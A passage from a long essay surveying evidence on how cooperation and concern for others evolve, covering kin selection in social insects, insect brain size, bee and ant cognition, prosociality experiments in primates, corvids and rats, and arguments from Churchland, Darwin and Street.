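> *rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses and *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, is the chance that a gene picked at random from the helper is also in the recipient because both inherited it from a recent ancestor. In most animals it is 0.5 between full siblings and 0.25 between half-siblings.

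Suppose an animal that helps its sibling has one fewer offspring, and the sibling raises three more. If they are full siblings, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than the one offspring the helper loses, so selection favours helping. If they are half-siblings, *rb* is only 0.75, so selection opposes it.

A worker raises her mother's young instead of her own, so in her case it is easier to count the young themselves. If she could have raised four offspring alone, each related to her by 0.5, they would count as 4 × 0.5 = 2. Five extra full siblings, also related to her by 0.5 on average, would count as 2.5, so she would pass on more of her genes by staying at home.

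### Sisters, half-sisters and brothers

Ants, bees and wasps have an unusual system of inheritance called haplodiploidy. Females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Males develop from unfertilised eggs, so they have only one set and no father.

This makes full sisters unusually close relatives. Half of a worker's genes came from her father, who had only one set to give, so a full sister certainly has them too. The other half came from her mother, and a sister has an even chance of sharing each of those. Half-sisters with unrelated fathers share only through the mother:

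> full sisters: ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75
>
> half-sisters: ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 0.25

Now suppose that the queen mated with *n* unrelated males, each of which fathered an equal share of her daughters. Two workers picked at random have the same father with probability 1/*n*, so their average relatedness is

> (1/*n*) × 0.75 + (1 − 1/*n*) × 0.25 = 0.25 + 0.5/*n*

With one male, the average is 0.75. With ten, which is not unusual for a honeybee queen, it is 0.30.

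A worker's relatedness to her brothers is 0.25 however many males the queen mated with, because a brother has none of the genes she got from her father. If the queen mated once, the worker's relatedness to her sisters is 0.75, so if she raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to them is 0.5. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* points out that this equals her relatedness to her own offspring. Her closer relatedness to her sisters therefore gives her no advantage. She could raise more sisters than brothers, but if every colony did this, males would become scarce and each would father more young, which would cancel the gain.

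| Relatedness of a worker to | Queen mated once | Queen mated with ten males |
|---|---|---|
| Her own offspring | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Her sisters, on average | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Her brothers | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Her sisters' sons, on average | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| **Siblings worth one offspring of her own** | **1.0** | **1.8** |

The sisters' sons matter because workers in many species can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. If the queen mated once, a worker is more closely related to her sisters' sons than to her brothers. If the queen mated with ten males, the worker is more closely related to her brothers, and more copies of her genes are passed on if the queen produces all the males. Honeybee workers do eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, so part of the harmony of a hive comes from policing.

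### Why close relatives don't always form colonies

Nine-banded armadillos are normally born as identical quadruplets, so their relatedness is 1, higher than in any beehive, yet they grow up to forage alone. Most haplodiploid insects are also solitary, whereas termites and naked mole-rats are eusocial without being haplodiploid. Under Hamilton's rule, high relatedness favors helping, but relatives still need a way to help that brings a large benefit at little loss to the helper. An armadillo digging for beetles can do little for its sister, but a wasp can feed larvae in a shared nest, guard them while others forage, and leave them in her sisters' care if she dies.

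Biologists disagree about how much a queen's number of mates mattered to the evolution of sterile workers. Jacobus Boomsma's monogamy hypothesis holds that sterile workers evolved only where a queen mated with one male for life. A worker was then as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring, so even a slight advantage in raising siblings was enough to favor helping. All eight known origins of eusociality in ants, bees and wasps seem to have occurred in species whose queens mated once. But this is weak evidence if nearly all the ancestral species mated once, as *The evolution of non-reproductive workers* argues, because the lineages that stayed solitary would also have started with single mating.

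Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, found in simulations that multiple mating often let helping spread faster. It made siblings less closely related but increased the chance that at least one would become a helper. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, revisited another model that had found no consistent benefit from monogamy. That model included only genes that made either all workers sterile or none, so they added genes with intermediate effects. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, criticized a model in which underfed daughters become helpers despite lower relatedness, objecting that it describes situations that have not occurred in nature.

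*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, a study of paper wasps, suggests how both sides could be partly right. In its model, eusociality can evolve even if queens mate two or three times, as long as colonies grow fast enough. At the growth rate measured in real wasps, however, it could evolve only if queens mated once and daughters helped for enough of the early season. Relatedness and productivity can make up for each other, but many ancestral colonies may not have been productive enough for eusociality to evolve without close kinship.

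None of these explanations requires the first workers to have been cleverer than their solitary relatives.

### Sacrifice without a motive

Hamilton's rule predicts which behaviour will spread, but it does not describe what goes on in the animal's head. A worker who dies defending the nest is a clear case of biological altruism, because she lowers her own reproductive success and raises another's. Psychological altruism means wanting another's good for its own sake, and either kind can occur without the other.

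Slime moulds show that biological altruism doesn't require wanting anything. They live in soil as independent single cells. When food runs out, thousands of them gather into a small stalk with a ball of spores on top. Roughly a fifth of the cells die to form the stalk, which helps the others spread to new places. The dead cells fit the biologist's definition of altruism as well as any honeybee does, though they had no nervous system. Psychological altruism can also occur without biological altruism. A mother who loves her child is psychologically altruistic, but her care, like an octopus's guarding of her eggs, is not biological altruism.

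A worker bee has a brain, so she might want her sisters to be safe, but selection would favour her sacrificing herself for them even if she were only reacting to an alarm scent.

Experiments suggest that simple cues control some behaviour that looks considerate. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, which helps to prevent disease. In the 1950s Edward O. Wilson and colleagues found that ants recognise the dead largely by chemicals such as oleic acid. When the researchers put these chemicals on live ants, other workers carried the struggling ants to the refuse pile. An ant that attended to how its nestmate was doing should have noticed the struggling. This doesn't prove that ants want nothing, since people also respond to misleading cues.

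### Did social life enlarge insect brains?

Scientists linked social life to bigger brains in insects before they did so in primates. In 1850 the French zoologist Félix Dujardin noticed that social bees have very large mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures involved in learning and memory. He took these to be the seat of insect intelligence.

In 2011 Sarah Farris and Susanne Schulmeister tested this by comparing 22 species of ants, bees, wasps and their relatives. Large, elaborate mushroom bodies were equally common in solitary and social species, according to *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* (Lihoreau, Latty and Chittka, 2012). These mushroom bodies seem to have evolved about 90 million years before social life did, when the insects' ancestors stopped eating plants and became parasitoids, which lay their eggs on or in other insects. A parasitoid has to find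 and overpower a suitable host, and some later species also had to remember where their nests were.

The lineage of these insects became clever first and social later, as the convergence claim needs, but the delay was 90 million years, and most descendants of the early parasitoids are still solitary. A good memory may have made social life possible, since a wasp that can't find her nest again can't raise young there with her daughters, but that doesn't mean it made social life likely.

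Social life may even have reduced the need for a large brain. In *Distributed cognition and social brains*, O'Donnell, Bulova and colleagues (2015) compared 29 species of wasp and found that the calyces were relatively smaller in social species than in solitary ones. The calyces are the parts of the brain's mushroom bodies that receive most of the incoming signals. Among the social species, their relative size did not depend on colony size. The researchers suggest that a wasp in a colony can rely on information from nestmates instead of working everything out alone.

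Later work makes this look less general. In *The Loss of Sociality Is Accompanied by Reduced Neural Investment*, Pahlke, Seid and colleagues (2020) note that the wasp result was not statistically significant after allowing for shared ancestry, because the sample included only one origin of social life. They found the opposite in sweat bees. The calyces made up 8.0 per cent of the brain in a social species and 5.3 per cent in a solitary species whose ancestors had been social. All 14 bees were females that had not yet lived with workers, so dealing with workers could not explain the social bees' larger calyces.

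But their result also rests on a single evolutionary change, and on seven bees of each species. The absolute volume of the calyces did not differ significantly, and much of the gap in percentages arises because the solitary bees had bigger brains overall. Pahlke and colleagues suggest that colony size might reconcile the two studies. Their social bee lives in colonies of about four workers, whereas the wasp colonies had between 20 and 4,000. In a tiny colony, a bee has companions to deal with but must still do most kinds of work herself.

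Broader comparisons have mostly found no effect of social life on brain size. *Feeding specialization and longer generation time are associated with relatively larger brains in bees* used measurements from 93 species and found that diet and the number of generations per year predicted relative brain size, but sociality did not. Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, found that ants in bigger colonies had bigger brains only because they had bigger bodies. Relative to body mass, brain size had no significant link with colony size (p = 0.62), although a sample of 11 species could miss a modest one. According to *A single-cell transcriptomic atlas tracking the neural basis of division of labour*, ants with very complex societies have about as many brain cells as solitary fruit flies.

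Defenders of the social intelligence hypothesis can reasonably reply that, in primates, it concerns rivalry and alliances between individuals, and a sterile worker has little to gain from either. In some species where females do compete to reproduce, their brains differ as the hypothesis predicts. Lihoreau and colleagues describe a bee, *Megalopta genalis*, in which dominant females have much larger mushroom bodies than their subordinates. The dominant females' mushroom bodies are also larger than those of females that breed alone, so living in company does not explain the difference by itself. Tierney, Jaumann and colleagues (2025), in *Brain development in a facultatively social allodapine bee aligns with caste*, found something similar in another small-colony bee. Subordinate workers had reduced mushroom bodies, while queens did not differ from females living alone.

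In *The Distributed Brainpower of Social Insects* (Yong, 2015), Dunbar accepted the wasp result and said that there are "many routes to sociality". That is a reasonable way to defend the social brain hypothesis, but it means that an animal's close cooperation is not by itself a sign that intelligence produced it.

### How clever is a bumblebee?

Social insects are more than simple machines. Lihoreau and colleagues list experiments in which bees learned rules, estimated small numbers and found efficient routes between flowers. Bumblebees can also learn to pull a string to get food, and *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* describes how the habit can spread from bee to bee.

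Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) ran the most demanding test so far in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. They put sugar solution in a box under a clear rotating lid. A bee could reach the sugar by pushing a red tab to turn the lid, but she first had to push away a blue tab that blocked the red one, and she got no reward for that first step.

Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and the third for 24, but no bee opened a box. Even training bees to open one was difficult. They wouldn't touch the blue tab until the researchers put sugar under it, and they tended to lose interest when the researchers took the sugar away. After about two days, however, some bees could open the box for just the final reward.

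Each of 15 untrained bees then foraged beside a trained one for 30 to 40 sessions. Five learned to open the box, although nobody had rewarded them for pushing the blue tab. Bridges and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that a nonhuman animal can learn from others what it could not discover alone. That ability is important for cumulative culture, in which people pass on and improve knowledge until no individual could have invented it.

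The result is impressive, but the evidence for "could not discover alone" is that three colonies failed, and Bridges and colleagues accept that one bee in a million might manage it. The learning may also have been simpler than it sounds. Some trained bees pushed the two tabs separately, while others squeezed past both in one continuous movement. All five successful learners had watched a squeezer. An observer that followed close behind a squeezer made nearly the same movement and then found sugar, so she could link the movement to the sugar without understanding what the blue tab did. This explanation is uncertain too, because ten of the 15 observers were paired with squeezers, and if technique made no difference, all five successes would fall among those ten about 8 per cent of the time.

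Bumblebees have some intelligence in the sense used here, because they learn and can adjust their behaviour. "Without much intelligence" therefore means with less than other animals, such as octopuses. That comparison is less secure than it looks, since nobody has given both animals the same problem, and the octopuses that levered a container through a hole had weeks of practice. The insects do show that cooperation doesn't increase in step with intelligence. A bumblebee is probably no cleverer than many solitary bees and far less clever than a chimpanzee, but she gives up much more for her companions.

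### Moving a load through a maze

A single ant's abilities are a poor guide to what ants can do together. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, gave ants and people the same puzzle at different scales. Both had to turn an awkwardly shaped load in a particular sequence to get it through narrow openings. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, which often carry large pieces of food home together.

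Giancotti summarises the results in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Groups of about seven solved it roughly half the time, and groups of about 80 always did, given enough attempts. About 60 per cent of people working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts. The figure was about 75 per cent for groups that could talk, but only about 17 per cent for groups that had to work in silence, wearing masks and glasses so that they could communicate only by pulling on the load. People did better than ants on average, although the best ant groups beat the worst human ones.

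The ants did better in groups, though none of them understood the puzzle. An ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls whichever way the load is already moving. When many ants do this, one newcomer can hardly change the load's direction, so the load keeps going, slides along a wall and often reaches an opening. A small group changes direction too easily and gets stuck. Dreyer and colleagues describe a large group's steady movement as a short-term memory, because the load's direction depends on what the group did earlier, even if no ant remembers it.

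People in silent groups did badly because they tended to agree quickly on the most obvious move, and the puzzle was designed so that this move was usually wrong.

Solving one puzzle can't show that a large group of ants is intelligent in general. The ants seem to follow the same rule whatever the shape of the obstacle, and the rule happened to work here. They might have failed in a maze where sliding along walls was a bad strategy. Other ant behaviour is a little more flexible. Ofer Feinerman, who took part in the study, says in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that individual ants' knowledge of the way home helps free a group from dead ends. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* describes ants removing obstacles from the path ahead of a load.

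### Is the colony the real individual?

Some biologists call an insect colony a superorganism, meaning that each insect is to the colony roughly what a cell is to a body. If they are right, we should compare an octopus with a whole colony rather than with a single ant.

There is a case for this in bees and ants whose workers rarely reproduce, because natural selection acts on a worker's abilities mainly through her colony's success. Some information also exists only at the level of the colony. When a honeybee swarm needs a new home, scouts visit different sites and dance to indicate the direction and distance. The swarm can settle on one site even though no bee has compared them all. Argentine ants find short routes between their nests by leaving scent trails. The scent evaporates, and ants complete short trips more often than long ones, so the shorter trails stay stronger. Lihoreau and colleagues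 call the trails an externalised memory.

The comparison between a colony and a body has limits. Honeybee workers eat one another's eggs because their reproductive interests differ, whereas healthy cells in a body have much less reason to compete. A bumblebee at a puzzle box also learns by herself. The best unit of analysis probably depends on the task, since the colony chooses a nest site but each bee learns which flowers to visit.

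If the colony is the right unit, though, the cooperation inside it is not evidence about social life, just as cooperation between an octopus's cells is not evidence that octopuses are sociable. We would have to judge whether a colony is social by how it treats other colonies, and most colonies compete with their neighbours or avoid them. An ant colony would then be a moderately intelligent individual that lives alone, more like an octopus than a chimpanzee.

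Ants count against the convergence claim in different ways depending on whether the unit is the individual or the colony, and the same ants can't support both arguments at once. Individual ants show that cooperation can evolve without much intelligence. A colony taken as one unit is a possible example of intelligence without social life, though a doubtful one, since it is unclear whether colonies are intelligent enough to count.

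### Where cooperation stops

Most ants recognise nestmates by smell. Every colony has its own mixture of waxy chemicals on its members' bodies, and an ant that meets a different mixture may threaten, flee or attack. Lihoreau and colleagues argue that this takes very little brainpower. An ant's sense organs may grow less sensitive to the smell that always surrounds it, so only strangers stand out. Recognising nestmates this way also removes any limit on the size of the society, since a worker needs to know one smell rather than thousands of individuals.

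Outside that boundary, colonies can be ruthless. Honeybees rob weak hives of their honey. Neighbouring colonies of honeypot ants in the American south-west hold tournaments in which hundreds of workers rear up and push at one another, usually with few deaths. But if one colony is much stronger, its workers may invade the other nest, kill the queen and carry off the young. Argentine ants in California form supercolonies with enormous numbers of nests spread over large areas. Workers move freely between nests within a supercolony, but where two supercolonies meet, their workers fight along the border for months, often with heavy losses.

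Hamilton's rule explains why helping outsiders rarely evolves. If *r*, the relatedness between helper and recipient, is close to zero, even a large benefit to the recipient won't make up for a real reproductive loss to the helper. But workers don't calculate relatedness. In a big Argentine ant supercolony, most nestmates are hardly more related than strangers, yet they cooperate because they recognize each other by the colony's smell.

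Amazon ants show even more clearly that workers serve the colony whose smell they have learned. They raid the nests of other ant species and bring back pupae, which are ants in the stage before adulthood. The captured ants emerge in the raiders' nest, learn its smell and spend their lives feeding the raiders' young. They get no genetic benefit from this, and they may defend the nest against ants from their original colony.

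Ants can also be gentle with useful outsiders. Many species guard aphids from predators in return for the sugary liquid that aphids excrete, though the same ants sometimes eat the aphids. The wars and the guarding count against the idea that cooperation tends to extend to outsiders once it is strong enough, because some of the closest cooperation in nature has existed for more than a hundred million years and is still usually limited to members of the same colony. They don't show what an ant would want if it were more intelligent.

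## Does living in groups make animals care about others for their own sake?

Natural selection explains why ants help their nestmates, but not what an ant wants, or whether it wants anything. Biologists call the reason a behaviour evolved its ultimate explanation, and what moves the animal at the time its proximate explanation. *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* (2015) points out that kin selection (the process Hamilton's rule describes) and the return of favours are both ultimate explanations of altruism. Neither therefore tells us the helper's motive.

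An animal can care about others for their own sake even if helping evolved because it spread the helper's own genes. People evolved a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, yet someone who drinks diet lemonade wants the sweetness and gets almost no energy. Similarly, selection favoured parents whose children survived, and one way to produce such parents was to make them want their children to be well. A mother who learns that her only son is infertile still cares about him, although he can't give her grandchildren. Beren Millidge thinks cooperation could produce final values (things valued for their own sake) in AI in a similar way.

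But evolution could also have made parents who respond to crying by reflex, or who help only because crying upsets them. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that a direct desire for the child's welfare is more dependable, because a parent who acts only to relieve its own distress won't help when the child's need doesn't upset it. This makes real concern plausible, but evolution might also have made the distress very dependable. And an animal can want another's welfare only if its brain can represent that welfare in some form.

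Experimenters try to tell these motives apart by changing what the animal gets out of helping. They usually call an action prosocial if it is voluntary and benefits another while the actor loses little or nothing. But an action's outcome may not reflect what the actor intended. *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes* (2025) gives the example of a toddler who offers a partner food picked up from the ground. The toddler is trying to help, even though the partner gains nothing. An animal fiddling with a lever, on the other hand, may feed its neighbour without meaning to.

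### Fifteen primate species and a sliding board

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave primates in 24 groups, from 15 species, a chance to feed their companions. Three of the groups were kindergarten children in Zurich. A board carrying a bowl of food stood on sloping rails outside the cage. An animal could pull the board closer by a handle but couldn't reach the bowl while holding it. The board slid back as soon as the animal let go, so an animal could eat only if another held the handle.

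The animals in each group first learned to use the handle to get food for themselves. They then had five sessions of 70 trials with food that only a companion could reach, and five with an empty bowl, to check that they weren't just playing with the board. A group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two food sessions in which one animal fed another, counting only animals that pulled significantly more when there was food to give.

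Lion tamarins provided food in 98.6 per cent of trials in their last session, while lion-tailed macaques provided none in their last two. The best predictor of the scores was allomaternal care, which is care that infants get from animals other than their mother. The table shows how much worse the other predictors did on AICc, a measure of how well a statistical model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. A gap of more than about 10 usually means the worse model has almost no support.

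| Predictor of unprompted giving | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Infant care by animals other than the mother | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance (how evenly the group shared food) | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Fission–fusion society | 23.8 | 29.4 |

Larger-brained species gave slightly less, although this link disappeared in models that also included infant care. The poor results for cooperative hunting and fission–fusion life mean little, because only two of the non-human species had each trait. All the species live in families or larger groups, yet several gave almost nothing, so group life is not enough to make a primate generous. The test can't show whether group life is necessary, because it included no solitary species.

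Helpers in a species with shared infant care have to look for chances to feed others' young, and an urge to give without being asked would make them do so. Human children fitted the pattern for the other primates, so Burkart and colleagues think human generosity began when our ancestors started to share childcare. Other apes leave nearly all childcare to the mother. In human societies, people other than the mother provide about half of it after early infancy, according to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2017). The same paper reports the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's argument that such helpers need some prosocial motive even if helping evolved through kin selection. However, some helpers may help only to avoid punishment by the group, which would make their help a means to an end.

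The small number of independent cases is again a problem. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid* (2016) notes that, apart from humans, the only species with extensive shared care were marmosets and tamarins, which all belong to one family. Shared care, the trait that matters most here, may therefore have evolved separately only twice among the 15 species. Eleven species were also represented by a single group, so *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014* (2021) questions whether more groups would give the same result. These monkeys also aren't generous in every test, since cotton-top tamarins, which were generous in this study, have failed to give food in a different experiment.

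### Crows, magpies and parrots

Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020) extended the test to a very distant lineage in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*. They tested 72 birds from eight species of the crow family, using a seesaw instead of the sliding board. A bird that landed on one perch brought food within reach of its companions, but had to stay there and go without while another bird ate.

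Cooperative breeders, in which more than two birds care for a brood, generally gave the most. Two groups of azure-winged magpies provided food in 98 and 64 per cent of trials, and carrion crows did so in 57 per cent. Among the other species, jackdaws provided food in 33 per cent of trials, ravens in 21, large-billed crows in 16, rooks in 2 and Siberian jays in none. One group of New Caledonian crows, Betty's tool-making species, provided food in 70 per cent of trials, but a single bird did all the giving. The other group of New Caledonian crows provided none.

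This supports the link with shared care, but not firmly. Only 12 birds in the study clearly landed more often when landing would feed a companion. The effect of cooperative breeding appeared mainly in females, while males gave more if their species nested in colonies. The overall model was also no longer reliable when Horn and colleagues left out the jackdaws.

The most generous species showed little generosity in another test. Horn, Zewald and colleagues (2021), in *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies*, taught birds to exchange tokens with a person for food, then gave tokens to birds that couldn't reach the person but had neighbours that could. The birds passed on almost none. Perhaps they are generous only with food, or perhaps they didn't see how a token would help.

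Parrot species differ in the same kind of test. African greys passed tokens to a partner that could use them, while blue-throated macaws did not, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (2022). But in *Assessing African grey parrots' prosocial tendencies in a token choice paradigm* (Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues, 2019), eight greys could choose between a token that rewarded both birds and one that rewarded only the chooser. They showed no preference for the token that rewarded both when one bird always chose, but they picked it more often when they took turns. That looks more like trading favours than concern, and the birds may not have fully understood the choice.

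### Do chimpanzees mean to help?

Researchers have given chimpanzees more of these tests than any other animal, and they still disagree about the results. The main positive evidence comes from *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007). Chimpanzees in a sanctuary helped an unfamiliar person about as much as human infants did, whether or not they got a reward. The chimpanzees also released a chain so that another chimpanzee could open a door and reach food.

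Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, suspected that chimpanzees might help others in experiments because the apparatus interests them. To test this, they gave the same action opposite effects in two groups. For six chimpanzees, releasing a peg unlocked a neighbour's food box, and for another seven it locked the box. Both groups released the peg at nearly the same rate at first, 83 and 86 per cent, and then lost interest. Had the researchers tested only one group, they might have reported kindness or spite, depending on which group they chose.

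The chimpanzees then learned how the box worked by using it. Those with the peg that unlocked it released the peg in 96 per cent of trials when they could go and eat, but in fewer than one in ten when only a neighbour could benefit.

Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, objected that the chimpanzees may not have realised that anybody needed help. Across six earlier studies, chimpanzees helped considerably more when the other animal signalled its need, for example by reaching for an object. Melis and colleagues also re-examined the videos of the chained door and found that a rattling chain did not make helping more likely, which counts against the idea that movement just attracted attention. Jensen, Tennie and Call answered in *Reply to ‘Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct’* (2018) that signals had not made their own chimpanzees more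 willing to release the peg. They added that begging can work as harassment, in which case the helper may only want it to stop.

The objection about visible need is fair, but it suggests that chimpanzees help only in narrow circumstances. An animal that strongly wanted its companions to eat, as an end in itself, should not need to be asked each time. A test in a more natural setting found unprompted giving. For *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (2021), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues installed a button in three enclosures at a Zambian sanctuary. Pushing it released fruit juice from a fountain too far away for the pusher to drink at the same time. The 29 chimpanzees that regularly used the button pushed it more as the weeks went by, and less when none of them could reach the juice.

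After about a third of the pushes, the chimpanzee headed for the fountain, presumably hoping for a drink. Pushing still increased when van Leeuwen and colleagues left those cases out, but they accept that their design can't separate concern from other motives. The three groups also differed greatly, and the more tolerant ones gave more. A result from one group may therefore be weak evidence about a whole species. This also applies to the negative result in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* (Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2022), which came from a single group of 13 bonobos.

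Failing one of these tests doesn't show a lack of concern for others, either. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) reviews a study in which five-year-old children, who most people would agree care about others, did not choose the option that also rewarded a partner, while chimpanzees did under some conditions.

### The solitary ape that handed over the stick

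Liebal, Vaish and colleagues (2014), in *Does Sympathy Motivate Prosocial Behaviour in Great Apes?*, compared all four kinds of non-human great ape. An ape watched a person either give grapes to its neighbour or offer the neighbour grapes but then eat them. The person then put banana slices beyond the neighbour's reach and gave the watching ape three sticks that the neighbour could have used to rake them in.

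Orangutans passed a stick to a neighbour in 34.5 per cent of trials when it would help and 5.2 per cent when it would not. Chimpanzees did so in 7.4 and 5.6 per cent of trials, respectively. Gorillas and bonobos passed on one stick each. Orangutans actively offered most of the sticks they passed on, whereas chimpanzees more often just let the neighbour take one.

The ape that lives mostly alone in the wild was the most helpful. This counts against the idea that group life makes animals care, but the orangutans may not have been acting out of concern. They trade objects more readily than other apes, and those at the zoo helped just as often when their neighbour had been fed as when it had been cheated. Orangutans at a sanctuary helped only after the cheating, in 4 of 11 pairs, but these animals were mostly young and raised by people, so their upbringing could explain it. If orangutans do have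 some concern for others, they may have inherited it from ancestors that lived in groups.

### Why would a rat free another rat?

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues shut a rat in a clear tube that only a rat outside could open. Most free rats learned to open it. When a second tube held chocolate, they usually opened both and left some chocolate for the other rat. This might be empathy, but *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026) also considers a simpler explanation, a basic desire for social contact.

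A rat that frees a cagemate to have company may well value company for its own sake. That would fit the convergence claim, since company is one of the things that intelligent beings are supposed to value in that way, but it would not be evidence that the rat cares about the other rat's welfare.

Contact is probably not the whole explanation. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour, describes a later experiment in which rats let a wet rat out of a pool even though it escaped into a separate chamber where they couldn't meet it. But the same review also reports that rats that had often freed a cagemate went on opening the tube just as often when it was empty, which suggests habit. *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), however, found that rats opened the tube sooner when it held a cagemate than when it was empty.

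Being in the tube may not even be unpleasant. In *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) found that hamsters chose to stay near a tube and kept entering it after being locked inside. The pool is a better test because, according to *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016), rats opened the door for a soaked rat but not when the pool was dry. In the same study, rats given an anti-anxiety drug still opened a tube to get chocolate but stopped freeing cagemates, so a rat probably has to be upset by another rat's distress before it helps.

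A rat upset by another's distress might want to end the other's distress or only its own. Psychologists separate these motives in people by letting them leave easily, since someone who only wants to feel better can do so. In 2019, Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues tried this with rats by adding a dark compartment where the free rat could hide. All but one of the rats with a hiding place still learned to open the tube holding the trapped rat, though they took longer than rats without one. This is some of the better evidence that a rat can want more than its own relief, although habit and a wish for company could also explain why they kept opening the tube.

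Rats also help some strangers. In 2014 Bartal's group found that white rats freed unfamiliar white rats, but freed unfamiliar rats of a black-hooded strain only if they had lived with a hooded rat. White rats raised from birth among hooded rats freed hooded strangers but not white ones. They had learned whom to help from the rats they grew up with, much as an Amazon ant's captives learn from the colony they grow up in.

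### Churchland on mothers and their young

Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works closely with neuroscience, argues in *Braintrust* (2011) that concern for others grew out of parental care. Every animal brain has systems that keep the animal itself alive, such as hunger, pain and fear. Young mammals are helpless, and evolution adapted these systems in their mothers so that a mother feels bad when her young are threatened or separated from her, much as she does when she is threatened herself. Small changes could then extend this concern to mates, relatives and friends. Churchland thinks moral rules came later, as social animals learned to solve the problems of living together.

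Voles are a favourite example. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and both parents care for the young, while montane voles live largely alone and the mothers raise their pups without help. The two species have different distributions of receptors for oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and nursing, and drugs that block these receptors can stop prairie voles from forming pairs. But in 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptors and found that they still formed pairs. This undercuts some of the neatest evidence for Churchland's broader argument, although that argument doesn't depend on a single hormone.

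If the argument is right, concern for others begins with parental care rather than with group life or intelligence. A mother bear lives without a group but may still want her cubs to be safe for their own sake, so a solitary life is poor evidence that an animal has no social values. But such concern can remain narrow, as montane voles and bears show. A mother bear eventually drives her cubs away, and male bears sometimes kill cubs. Parental care seems to provide a motive to help without determining which other animals benefit. The results from marmosets and magpies suggest that sharing the care of young is one thing that extends this concern to more animals.

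### Darwin's virtuous bees

Charles Darwin also suspected that the pleasure animals take in company grew out of affection between parents and young. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that any animal with strong social instincts "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect approached the human level.

Darwin's argument depends on memory. Social instincts are always present, while hunger or anger is intense for a short time and then fades. An animal that gives in to such an impulse will feel dissatisfied later, when it remembers what it did and only the social instinct remains. Darwin's example was a swallow that migrates and leaves her late brood to die, because the urge to migrate is briefly stronger than the urge to feed them. He thought she would feel agonies of remorse if she could keep picturing the chicks dying of cold. Language would then let a community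 tell its members what it expects of them, and habit would strengthen their obedience.

In Darwin's account, intellect turns existing social instincts into a conscience. He gives no reason to expect that a clever octopus would develop a conscience. He also denied that other species would arrive at human morality. He wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and think it "a sacred duty", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. These people would still have a conscience, but they would feel guilty for sparing a brother.

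The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin replied in his second edition that human societies had often practised infanticide, so there was little reason to expect mildness. Sidgwick was in effect defending the convergence claim, and Darwin was pointing out that the evidence from humans, the only intelligent species they could examine, didn't support it very well.

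Darwin was more hopeful that concern could extend to outsiders. Social instincts at first cover only an animal's own community, but he thought that as tribes merged into nations, people would see by simple reasoning that they should extend their sympathy to fellow citizens they had never met. After that, only an artificial barrier would keep them from extending it to people of all nations. This is a rare argument that intelligence itself widens concern, though it assumes the creatures already have some sympathy.

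### Would reason correct what evolution chose?

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) uses the same kind of thought experiment. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's offspring was sometimes right, and the mothers might not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might value our own survival only so far as it helped the community.

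Street argues against moral realism, here the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone values. Evolution has strongly shaped our values, so a realist has to explain how its influence relates to these independent truths. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had pushed us towards the truth. If they are related, the realist must claim that our ancestors survived because they detected moral truths. Street thinks a better scientific explanation is that people who felt they ought to feed their children left more descendants, whether or not they were right. Street concludes that value depends on what beings value, so a species with very different values need not be mistaken.

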